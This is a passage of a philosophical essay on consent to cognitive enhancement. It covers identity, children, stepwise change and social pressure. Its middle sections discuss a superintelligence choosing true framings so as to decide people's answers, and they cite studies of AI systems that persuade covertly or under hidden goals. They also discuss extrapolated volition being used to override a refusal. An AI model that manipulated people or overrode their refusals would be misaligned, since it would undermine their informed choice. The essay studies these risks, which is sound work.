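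These tests could expose a procedure that makes people approve of anything, but they would be much less able to show whether a particular new value grew out of a person's old ones or replaced them. Paul and Healy say that to settle this experimentally, researchers would need to control whether a treatment draws out a given person's existing preferences or creates new ones, which researchers have no way to do.

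*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses views on which replacing a person's desires matters, even if the enhanced person is truly happy. On these views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but there is no value in creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. A man who loves his wife would therefore gain nothing from a procedure that makes him stop loving her and love crossword puzzles instead, even if he then had an endless supply of puzzles. Some people might think the change doesn't matter, provided the enhanced person is truly happy.

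### Whether the same person remains

If the change were large enough, the person who agreed to it might not be the one who received the benefits. Philosophers distinguish personal identity, which is whether someone is literally the same individual as before, from whether they still have the character and values that made them who they were. A person can lose that character and those values and still be the same individual. Paul and Healy note that a new parent or a returning soldier may feel like a new person but doesn't need a new driver's license, since they are still the same individual.

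Losing their values can matter as much to people as dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Even if the rich man he becomes is very happy, the young man doesn't regard that happiness as his own.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar applies this kind of worry to enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate improvements but opposes radical ones, which would raise abilities far beyond what is now humanly possible. He argues that people value many activities and relationships from a human point of view, and that radical enhancement could cut them off from these and weaken their connection to their own past. After enhancement, someone who had spent ten years writing a novel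 might find it as trivial as a nursery rhyme. For Agar, the enhanced person's contentment doesn't show that the change was good for the novelist.

*Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) argues the opposite, that a much longer healthy life, greater intelligence and richer emotions could be very good for the person who acquires them. Children grow into adults with interests they could not have understood, and few people regard this as the death of the child. Bostrom suggested it would help a person survive the change if it were gradual, added abilities without removing old ones, and preserved their memories, their relationships and many of their basic desires.

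Bostrom's comparison of enhancement to a child's growth shows that people can survive a great change, but adults have less reason to want enhancement than children have to grow up. Remaining a child for life would be a misfortune, whereas an adult who declines enhancement can still have a full human life. Agar's objection is strongest against enhancements that fail Bostrom's conditions. If the novelist still loved the novel and could also write better ones, it is hard to see what would have been lost.

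No one knows whether those conditions can hold for a very large increase in intelligence. Studies of what people consider essential to the self are mildly encouraging. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people regard moral traits as more central to a person's identity than other mental traits. If so, friends might accept a far more intelligent person as the same one as long as that person was still kind and honest. Their opinion would not settle whether it was the same person, but it indicates that enhancement should leave moral traits unchanged.

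Gradual change makes survival more plausible because each stage closely resembles the one before, but the total change is just as large. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) counts growing from ten years old to thirty as a transformative experience, alongside sudden ones such as combat. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) also argues that many such experiences build up slowly. Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering a particular day, from overlapping chains of them. A person changed over 500 years could have an unbroken chain back to the beginning but remember nothing from the first century. Someone who cares about the chain should find this acceptable, but someone who cares about direct connections would have gradually lost most of what they wanted to keep.

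### Children and people who cannot decide

Embryos can't consent, and embryo selection and most gene editing can't be postponed until the child is old enough to decide. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing genes to give a child particular abilities. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and give up the piano lessons, but she has no comparable way to answer a genetic choice her parents made before she was born. Habermas fears that she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed part of her. He accepts editing to prevent severe disease, because parents can reasonably presume the child would agree.

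Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2001 that parents choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, and that intelligence is relevant to that choice. He also sees no deep moral difference between improving a child's abilities through biology and improving them through diet or schooling, which also change a child's brain before the child can consent. A good memory is useful in almost any life, so giving a child one need not commit her to the life her parents planned.

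Habermas is concerned that another person chose the child's genes on purpose. Her lack of consent can't be his whole objection, because a child whose parents do nothing hasn't chosen her genes either. His concern is most convincing for narrow traits, such as those suited to a violinist. It is weaker for general intelligence, though a bright child may still feel pressure to justify the expense.

A child whose parents selected her as an embryo can't easily claim that the choice harmed her, because she would not exist without it. Editing may not raise this puzzle, since an edit to a single embryo could harm the child who grows from it.

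Parents already make transformative choices for children after birth. Deaf children benefit most from cochlear implants received before about age three, so parents usually have to decide and can't avoid the choice by waiting. An implant gives access to hearing society, but may also mean growing up outside a deaf community with valuable traditions. This example is a reason to distinguish changes that must happen early from those that can wait. If a safe drug could raise intelligence equally well at 5 or at 25, parents would have little excuse for not letting the child decide later.

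For adults who lack capacity, a relative or guardian usually decides, sometimes guided by instructions the patient wrote earlier. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still have values, even when they can't follow the facts of their treatment, and that these present values should count for more than the old instructions.

If a treatment could restore such a patient's abilities, doctors could give just enough for the patient to make decisions again, then ask before going further. This wouldn't work as well for someone with a lifelong intellectual disability, who has no earlier level to return to. The treatment that made them able to consent might already have changed what they care about, and their later approval would raise the endorsement problem again. Their present likes, fears and attachments are the best evidence of what they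 would want, and a guardian should be reluctant to override them when the person is content.

### Ten small steps or one large one

Suppose a woman with an IQ of 100 can choose between two procedures. One permanently raises her score by 100 points at once. The other raises it in ten reversible steps of 10 points each. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit would have thought the steps more reasonable. She suggested approaching life-changing decisions in ways that reduce the break with the past and leave a way back, such as living together before marriage.

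IQ scores compare people with one another, so it is possible to calculate how many people naturally score at each level.

| Step | IQ | Share of people at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 150 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 7 | 170 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 in 76 billion |

During the first few steps, she could talk to many people who already think at the next level. They could describe their lives to her, though not what it is like to change. By the seventh step there would be few such people, and at the tenth there would probably be none. Tests also can't measure intelligence reliably at that level, so a score of "200" would mean little.

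Unlike the single procedure, small steps would also help her understand what she was agreeing to. At 110 she would know what one increase had been like and could better guess what the next would be like. If a step caused headaches or made her cold toward her friends, she could undo it before taking another.

But being able to reverse a step only helps if she wants to. If a step made her approve of it, she would keep the ability to go back and never use it. Going back might also fail to restore her old life. Paul notes that some choices only seem reversible, because nobody can erase the experience. A woman who returned to 100 might remember having understood things that she could no longer follow, and miss them for the rest of her life.

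Enhancement in steps has a further problem, even if no step itself causes the person to approve of the change. The woman at 110 decides whether to go to 120, the woman at 120 decides about 130, and so on. Suppose each step preserves 90 percent of the core values she had just before it. Each new self would find the next one familiar, but after ten steps only about 35 percent of her original values would remain (0.9¹⁰). The woman at 100 might have rejected that result, but nobody asked her about it. In this respect the single irreversible procedure is better, because the person who accepts it has to consider the whole change.

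She could deal with part of this by returning to 100 after each step and deciding from there whether to go on. Someone similar to the original woman would then make each decision, drawing on her memories and on notes she had made while enhanced. If her approval disappeared each time she came back, that would be a warning. This works best for the lower steps, because her notes from a month at 180 might make no sense to her at 100. It wouldn't work with an upload restored from a saved copy, which would not remember the trial.

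Alternatively, she could set limits before she began, such as stopping if she lost interest in her children. These would resemble the instructions people write in case they develop dementia. One reason to respect those instructions is that the earlier self is more capable, but here the later self would be more capable and might have found a real mistake in the limits. Letting her remove them whenever she disagreed would make them useless. She could instead require that a few unenhanced friends first understand and accept her reasons. That would protect her original values for as long as her friends could follow her reasoning.

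## Accepting an offer from something far smarter than you

A single superintelligence might design the enhancement procedure, carry it out, explain it and decide which alternatives to mention, and nobody of similar ability would be available to give a second opinion. By contrast, a surgeon who recommends an operation usually didn't invent it, and the patient can ask another surgeon who knows just as much. Even if everything the superintelligence said was true and people were free to refuse, its wording could determine their answer.

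### How the wording can decide the answer

Suppose a superintelligence offers a woman a memory implant. It could tell her that nine in ten people who have one would never go back, or that one in ten would go back if they could. Both statements report the same fact, but she would accept only after hearing the first. If the superintelligence can predict this, it can choose her answer by choosing which statement to make. It has not lied to her or forced her, so her decision seems to meet the usual conditions of informed consent.

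The machine's control over a person's answer grows with the number of true descriptions of the offer it can choose from. Suppose each description has a 30 percent chance of getting a yes from her, independently of the others.

| True descriptions available | Chance that at least one would get a yes | Chance that at least one would get a no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| 3 | 66 percent | 97 percent |
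| 5 | 83 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 10 | 97 percent | over 99.9 percent |

Suppose a machine can describe the offer in ten ways, each of which would get a yes from 30 percent of people, independently of the others. If it could predict each person's responses perfectly, it could choose descriptions that get a yes from 97 percent of people, or a no from almost everyone. Real responses are not independent, because someone who has firmly decided to refuse will do so however the machine describes the offer. The calculation applies to people who are undecided, which could be most people when the offer is this unfamiliar.

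A kind machine would have the same problem, because it has to use some wording and knows which answer each one would produce. It could show people all ten descriptions, though the order might still influence them. It could also pick one at random, so that at least it would not be choosing their answer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and sound reasons to judge for themselves, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. Choosing between the two sentences about the implant is manipulation by this definition, because it exploits a bias in how people react to gains and losses. But if the machine had ten sound arguments and used the one it knew would persuade the woman, that would look like rational persuasion, and she would still make the choice the machine intended.

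### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario, a friendly superintelligence gives everyone a choice and then does as they ask. He rejected this idea in two essays in December 2008, writing that he had believed it partly because it was easy to sell. The future sounds less frightening if people imagine themselves in control, since they can tell themselves they won't choose anything awful. He compared them to an acquaintance who drives across the country because flying scares him, although driving is more dangerous. Psychologists have found that people often choose badly and are poor judges of their own decision-making.

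One of the essays discusses *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which machines will alter anyone's mind on request. A person can destroy their own judgment in a moment of anger, and afterward nobody may cure them against their will. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the machines' help. He suggested that the more dangerous a change is, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. Anyone who wanted to edit their own brain would first have to learn neuroscience, and for the most dangerous changes they would also have to make the discoveries themselves. He hoped that by then they would know better than to hurt themselves. He compared this restriction to gravity, which keeps people from leaving Earth until they build a spaceship, but which nobody considers tyranny.

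However, skill is a poor test of wisdom. A brilliant neuroscientist can still be reckless, and learning to change a brain is easier than learning to repair one after a change goes wrong. The rule would also deny enhancement to people who find neuroscience too hard, some of whom might benefit most.

In the other essay, *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. He imagined a video game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy to the goal. The game would be less fun even for a player who never used the corridor. In the same way, someone who has practiced the piano for years might lose heart if a machine offered to install the skill overnight.

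He also drew on research associated with the psychologist Barry Schwartz suggesting that more choices can make people less happy. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others, and people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. This is the weakest part of his case, because a reader of the essay later pointed to research that found no significant effect of this kind, but the corridor example doesn't depend on it.

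Yudkowsky's last reason was that a superintelligence might know a person would choose badly, while someone who hides an option from a friend is only guessing. He asked whether it is benevolent to offer a choice that people are certain to get wrong. But a machine that could predict a person's answer to every wording might also find a wording that led them to choose well. It would then have to decide whether to steer them or say nothing.

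### The charge of paternalism

Withholding options from adults treats them like children. A reader of *Harmful Options* asked who could be trusted to remove people's choices, and whether doing so would be justified without those people's trust. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He thought parents were an exception because they know far more than their children, have natural motives to care for them, and can draw on long human experience of raising them.

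Like a parent, a benevolent superintelligence would know more than the people it looked after and would care about them, but nobody would have experience of living under one. A parent's authority ends when the child grows up, whereas a machine that decided which enhancements to mention would also be deciding whether people ever outgrew its care.

Mistakes in withholding an enhancement would also be hard to notice. If the machine wrongly concluded that people couldn't cope with a better memory, they might never learn that one was possible, so they would have no reason to complain. If it offered something harmful, the people it hurt could at least warn others.

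People could instead choose which offers they never want to receive, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. They would be limiting their own options, so this avoids the charge of paternalism. But they would have to know roughly what the offers would be, and decide before one became tempting.

### What persuasion experiments found

No experiment has tested whether an AI can determine a person's answer through its choice of wording. Researchers have instead measured how far people's views move on average when an AI argues for one side.

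*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debating champions, professional fundraisers and ordinary people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Elite debaters raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the participants who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

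AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A superintelligence that told only the truth might therefore be as persuasive as one that also made false claims.

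Today's systems tend to become less truthful as they become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Special training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and better instructions by up to 27 percent, but these methods also made the models less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect, which suggests that current systems' persuasiveness does not yet come from predicting how a particular person will respond.

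AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people in the UK. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. Someone already inclined to accept enhancement might likewise need little persuasion to do so.

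Looking for manipulative tricks would be an unreliable way to detect this kind of influence. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either discuss policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. In the policy discussions, the model used tricks such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Both versions usually outperformed the cards on investments, but on health the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

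A smaller experiment looked at moral judgments, which are closer to the values that enhancement might change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and had fallen to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably didn't notice its influence. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion. The researchers report that they ruled this out as the explanation, but a study this small needs repeating.

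The closest thing to a test of personal decisions is a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). About 75 percent of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. More than 60 percent did so even when the advice was high-stakes. But 59.5 percent of a comparison group that chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the 75 percent figure exaggerates the effect. The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

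Hidden persuasion had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. Some of the chatbots quietly argued against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since 40 percent of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income.

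An offer of enhancement would remove that obstacle, because people would want to talk about it, probably for hours. The open conversation is therefore the better comparison. The fading of AI's effects is also less reassuring when a decision is permanent. A change of opinion that wears off after ten months does little harm, but a person who agreed to an irreversible operation in the first week could not undo it when their old opinion returned.

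None of these experiments asked anyone to risk their memories, relationships or life. People have little reason to resist a stranger's argument about a petition, and they might be far more careful about their own brains. But a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than the systems in these experiments. The results show that people's answers can change a good deal in a few minutes, but we can't estimate from them how many people would accept an offer this serious.

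### Asking what people would want

If wording can change people's answers this much, a superintelligence might instead work out what they would say under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed building the first superintelligence to work out people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected longer.

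He used a man named Fred as an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, while his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Harder questions need more extrapolation, so Yudkowsky described three things for the machine to estimate:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would agree about the diamond at once, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.
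- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might become any of several people with different wishes.
- Muddle is how far Fred contradicts himself, such as by wanting a banana only when he doesn't have one.

The machine would then look for wishes that people share. In this vote, strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than imposing it. Where people's wishes remained unpredictable, the machine would leave the options open, and if it found too little agreement to proceed, it would shut down safely. Yudkowsky expected the first version to design its own replacement, and by the end of the paper he was unsure whether these voting rules belonged in the first version.

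He admitted that the result could be terrible for a minority. If 80 percent of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to build in a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone. At most, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off.

One correspondent objected that the majority could coerce people who only wanted to be left alone, and suggested following each person's own volition. Yudkowsky answered that people could move from a collective system to an individual one later, but not the other way around. An individual system would also have to follow the volition of a six-month-old baby, who may not want to become an adult human.

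This method could overrule a refusal. Yudkowsky thought that even a good future would contain things that horrify people today, and suggested, for example, that everyone might be uploaded whether they liked it or not. He thought that other humans should accept Fred's refusal once Fred had heard the arguments, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He did not think the same rule had to apply to a superintelligence.

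Critics of hypothetical consent deny that it binds anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, a court can't make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want only because they can't ask her, and that reason doesn't apply to a patient who is awake and refuses.

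Yudkowsky might have accepted much of this. He wrote that the extrapolated result would have "no moral authority" and that he would feel no duty to agree with it. He argued that the programmers have to give the machine some aim, and this one favors nobody in particular. That supports using extrapolation to choose the machine's aims, but not treating its result as a patient's signed consent.

Extrapolating what people would want includes imagining them as more intelligent, which is a problem when the choice is about enhancement. The machine would be asking an enhanced version of the woman whether she should be enhanced, so the endorsement problem would return. Extrapolation is more trustworthy when the imagined woman differs only slightly from the real one, as when the machine predicts that she would refuse an implant if she knew it caused headaches.

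In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) still consider this family of theories promising because simpler aims look worse. For a machine built to satisfy people's desires, the easiest method might be to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that fulfills people's values by changing them.

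The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that the method would give an answer. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) pointed out that a prediction of what people would come to want is a range of possible futures, and that no single wish may hold across all of them. If the machine then shut itself down, other groups could still build a superintelligence by other means. Hibbard preferred a machine that kept interacting with people to one that calculated their "final" volition in advance. He also found it inconsistent to mock machines that judge happiness by smiles while relying on a machine that would recognize screams.

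Calling the calculation "final" is partly unfair, since Yudkowsky meant it only as a starting point. But Hibbard's preference for continued interaction matters for consent, because people who can keep responding to a machine can correct it when it has misjudged them.

### Protecting the decision

A waiting period would help prevent hasty decisions. If the 12.9-point effect of a conversation with AI shrank by the same proportion each month, reaching 1.9 points after ten months, more than 90 percent of it would remain after two weeks and about a third after six months. Real fading may be faster at first. In a side experiment about social media, Velez and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks. Either way, a two-week wait would be too short. A wait of several months would work only if the AI didn't keep trying to persuade people, and those who were dying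 might not have that long.

Independent advisers could check the machine's claims, which people are bad at doing themselves. The best adviser would be another superintelligence with a different maker and nothing to gain from the answer. If there were only one superintelligence, the adviser would have to be less capable, and might miss whatever the supplier had left out. People may also choose the wrong adviser. Stanford University (2026) reported that users preferred agreeable chatbots, even though these chatbots left them more convinced that they were right. So someone other than the customer or the supplier might have to choose the adviser.

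Limiting how the supplier talks would be simpler. Holding AI to human speed and message length removed its advantage over the practiced debaters, though it remained as persuasive as they were. People could also write one standard description of the offer, so that the machine couldn't tailor the wording to each person. To see how much the wording mattered, they could randomly give some people a description written by supporters and others one written by opponents. If 80 percent accepted after reading the first and 30 percent after the second, the wording would have decided the answer for at least half of them, and it would be hard to treat a yes as settled.

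A person can't set limits in advance that cover every offer, so they might also appoint a guardian who can refuse for them. A guardian who talked to the same machine would add little protection, because a machine that could persuade the person and the guardian 97 percent of the time each would still persuade both about 94 percent of the time. The guardian should therefore see only the standard description and the person's own written reasons.

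A trial period would let people replace some of the machine's predictions with their own experience. At the end of the trial, they should be returned to normal automatically, even if they ask to stay enhanced, again because of the endorsement problem. If the enhancement is an implant, someone other than the supplier would need to be able to switch it off, or returning to normal would depend on the supplier's goodwill.

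## Pressure to enhance and the position of those who refuse

Other people could make enhancement hard to refuse even if no machine tried to persuade anyone. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good candidates for the same promotion. If one of them becomes more capable, that person gets the promotion and gains 5 units of well-being, while the other loses 5. If they remain equally capable, each has an even chance, so on average neither gains nor loses. Enhancement itself lowers a person's well-being by 2 units because of the money, time and risk involved.

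The table gives Ana's average result. In one column, only rank matters. In the other, enhancement also brings her a benefit of 3 that doesn't depend on rank, such as being able to enjoy harder books.

| Ana | Ben | Only rank matters | Extra benefit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Enhances | Refuses | +3 | +6 |
| Refuses | Enhances | −5 | −5 |
| Enhances | Enhances | −2 | +1 |

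When only rank matters and Ben refuses, Ana gains 3 units by enhancing and 0 by refusing. If Ben enhances, she loses 2 by enhancing and 5 by refusing. Ana is therefore better off enhancing whether or not Ben does, and the same is true for him. So both enhance, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if nobody had made the offer. No one threatened either of them, so a doctor using a standard checklist would accept their consent as valid. They could agree to refuse together, but each would then be tempted to cheat.

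With the extra benefit, both end up 1 unit better off. More generally, let P be the prize, B the benefit that doesn't depend on rank, and C the cost. Each person enhances if P + B is greater than C, but both gain only if B alone is greater than C. If C is between B and P + B, both freely choose to enhance and end up worse off.

The extra benefit makes the pressure stronger. When Ben enhances, refusing leaves Ana 3 units worse off than enhancing would if only rank matters, and 6 units worse off if there is also a benefit. Now suppose Ana values her mind as it is, so that for her the drawbacks of changing it total 6 units. Enhancing alongside Ben leaves her 3 units worse off than if neither had enhanced, but refusing would leave her 5 units worse off, so she still enhances. Enhancement could thus benefit most people and still trap a minority who would have been happier without it.

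### Rank and other benefits

Places at leading colleges are a positional good, because a place given to one student is unavailable to others. In a US survey, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) told participants that about 3 percent of high school seniors attend a top-100 college, and asked them to assume that choosing an embryo by its genes would raise a child's chance to 5 percent. The chance could be that high only while few parents chose embryos this way. If colleges added no places and a selected child remained five-thirds as likely as other children to get in, a selected child's chance would fall toward 3 percent as more parents did so.

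| Parents who select | Selected child's chance | Other children's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 4.7 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| All | 3.0 percent | No such children |

Once 90 percent of parents select embryos, a selected child's chance is barely better than any child's was before selection began, but a child whose parents refuse has lost more than a third of that original chance. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses embryo-screening companies of pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

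Other gains in intelligence make no one worse off. Amodei argues that good decisions in public health and economic policy depend heavily on intelligence. He points to the campaign that eliminated smallpox and to the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year after planners got a few important policies right. When planners make better decisions, even people who refuse enhancement benefit.

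These examples show that both kinds of gain exist, but not which would be larger for an enhanced person. If a superintelligence already planned the vaccination campaigns, an enhanced human planner would add little, and the remaining benefits of enhancement would be mostly private pleasures and rank. But cheap goods would also make some prizes less important, because losing a promotion matters less to someone who doesn't need the salary.

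### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they would not want a computer chip in their brain that let them process information more quickly and accurately. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports a 2022 survey in which 78 percent said no to such a chip and 20 percent said yes. Fifty-six percent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, and 13 percent thought it would be a good idea. In 2016, about two-thirds said they would not want a chip offering a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", but the two surveys' questions differed too much to establish a trend.

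In the 2022 survey, 60 percent thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, and 78 percent did not want one themselves. These shares add up to 138 percent, so at least 38 percent must both not want a chip and expect most people to feel pressure to get one.

Small differences in wording change the meaning of survey findings about brain chips. Pew Research Center found that 59 percent would consider widespread use of the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported that six in ten would consider having a chip themselves, which is a different claim. In a 2024 YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories, 20 percent of people said they would consider a commercial brain chip (25 percent of men and 15 percent of women).

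People are more open to choosing among embryos. Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 Americans how likely they were to use one of three services to improve a child's chance of attending a top college. They told respondents to assume that the service was free and, if it was genetic, that it was safe and that they were already using in vitro fertilization. The average likelihood was 43 percent for embryo selection, 34 percent for gene editing and 69 percent for a course preparing for the college admissions test.

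Despite its title, the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos* reports that 65 percent of 735 Americans would test embryos for low IQ. Another 732 people read about pairs of embryos and chose one from each pair. An above-average chance of low IQ made an embryo 32 percentage points less likely to be picked, compared with 40 points for heart disease. The researchers think people were more willing to test than in earlier surveys partly because the question was about avoiding low IQ rather than selecting for high IQ. Parents could want to avoid low IQ without wanting a child who outranks others.

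Meyer and colleagues also tested social pressure directly. They told half of the participants that 10 percent of people in a similar position used the service, and the other half that 90 percent did. The higher figure raised willingness to use each service by 4 or 5 points. The effect was modest, but because they promised both groups the same improvement in their child's chances, the survey measured the wish to do what others do more than the fear of falling behind.

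People who refuse enhancement now may later accept it. A 1969 poll found that most Americans objected to in vitro fertilization. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first baby conceived this way, over 60 percent supported it and would consider using it.

### Stimulants at university and at work

Some healthy people already take prescription stimulants to study or work. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness*, Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014) described hypothetical drugs to 2,877 students at German universities and varied how many of the students' peers used them. Students were more willing to take a drug if many peers did, and less willing if the people around them strongly disapproved. But 65.3 percent firmly refused such drugs. The researchers also cite a study in which 66 percent of respondents said they would probably refrain from stimulants even if others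 used them.

People can feel pressure even when few of their rivals take anything. In a German study, *The relevance of pharmacological neuroenhancement for stress and resilience*, 83.1 percent of students believed that students take prescription or illegal substances to improve their thinking. Only 5.4 percent had taken any in the past month, either for that purpose or to cope with the stress of studying. According to *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities*, however, users' friends often disapprove of the drugs, which may discourage people from using them or from admitting it.

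*Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse* estimates that, within one year, about 1.8 million people in Germany misused prescription drugs to improve their thinking, about 400,000 of them relatively often. It warns of "indirect coercion", in which people who learn that a colleague uses drugs start taking them to keep up.

Surgeons under more pressure to perform at work were more likely to have taken drugs to improve their thinking or mood, according to *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement*. On an anonymous questionnaire, 8.9 percent of the surgeons admitted using drugs to improve their thinking. The figure was 19.9 percent with a method that hides each person's answer even from the researchers, so ordinary surveys may miss more than half of users.

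Pressure to perform can also come from sources other than rivals. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026), a German review of performance-enhancing substances, concludes that people use them mainly to get through tiredness, stress, heavy demands or pain. In one survey it cites, 3.7 percent of 22,101 German adults had taken prescription drugs for performance within a year, while 62.4 percent had used caffeinated drinks. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* (Jones and Newton, 2024) also found low reported use among British students, with inconclusive signs of an increase.

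These drugs are a weak test of how people would respond to real enhancement, because they do so little for healthy adults. Sattler and colleagues found students more willing to take a drug that promised a larger improvement. An enhancement that worked well would probably spread more widely, and it would leave those who refused further behind.

### Four outcomes for humans

People who refuse enhancement would have to live alongside machines as well as enhanced people. David Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence:

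- Extinction: no humans remain.
- Isolation: humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: humans share a world with machines that far surpass them.
- Integration: humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to refuse enhancement. People living in isolation can refuse for as long as the machines and the enhanced leave them alone, but they might also miss out on discoveries made elsewhere. A woman who wants to keep her mind as it is may still want a new cancer drug, so she would need some contact with whoever makes it.

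Refusing enhancement would be easiest if everyone refused and humans remained inferior to the machines, because no one would lose rank among humans by refusing. Chalmers doubts that this outcome would work, since the machines would think enormously faster than people, and he fears it would make human lives much less significant. He finds it more attractive if the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he would still prefer to be their equal.

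Only people who accept enhancement can integrate with the machines. If most people do, those who refuse will be left isolated or inferior. A modest enhancement wouldn't prevent this, because Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. Someone whose IQ rose by 10 points would move ahead of her neighbors but remain far behind the machines.

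Even people who choose integration have a reason to want others to refuse. Chalmers thinks a faithful upload would probably be conscious, but some philosophers believe only biological brains can be conscious. If they are right, uploading would end a person's experience, and those who had refused would be the only people left.

### Pedestrians and the Earth

The Earth refuge that Yudkowsky imagined for "pedestrians", the people who decline enhancement, is a form of isolation. He thought it fair to leave them the planet if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth makes up about three millionths of that mass, so about 25,000 of 8.2 billion people would be enough. If the Sun doesn't count, the number rises to about 18 million.

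Mass is a poor measure of Earth's value, though. People who left might still care about their grandparents' graves or the city where they grew up, and material from Jupiter could not replace those places. They could reasonably ask for a right to visit, which would make the refuge less isolated.

The refuge would also need protection. Yudkowsky feared that if there were many independent superintelligences, an aggressor among them would consume everyone not already protected by another. He compared waiting for an aggressor to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that the first 300 included none. Pedestrians couldn't defend themselves with twentieth-century weapons, so he wanted the Sysop, his single overseer, to watch over Earth too.

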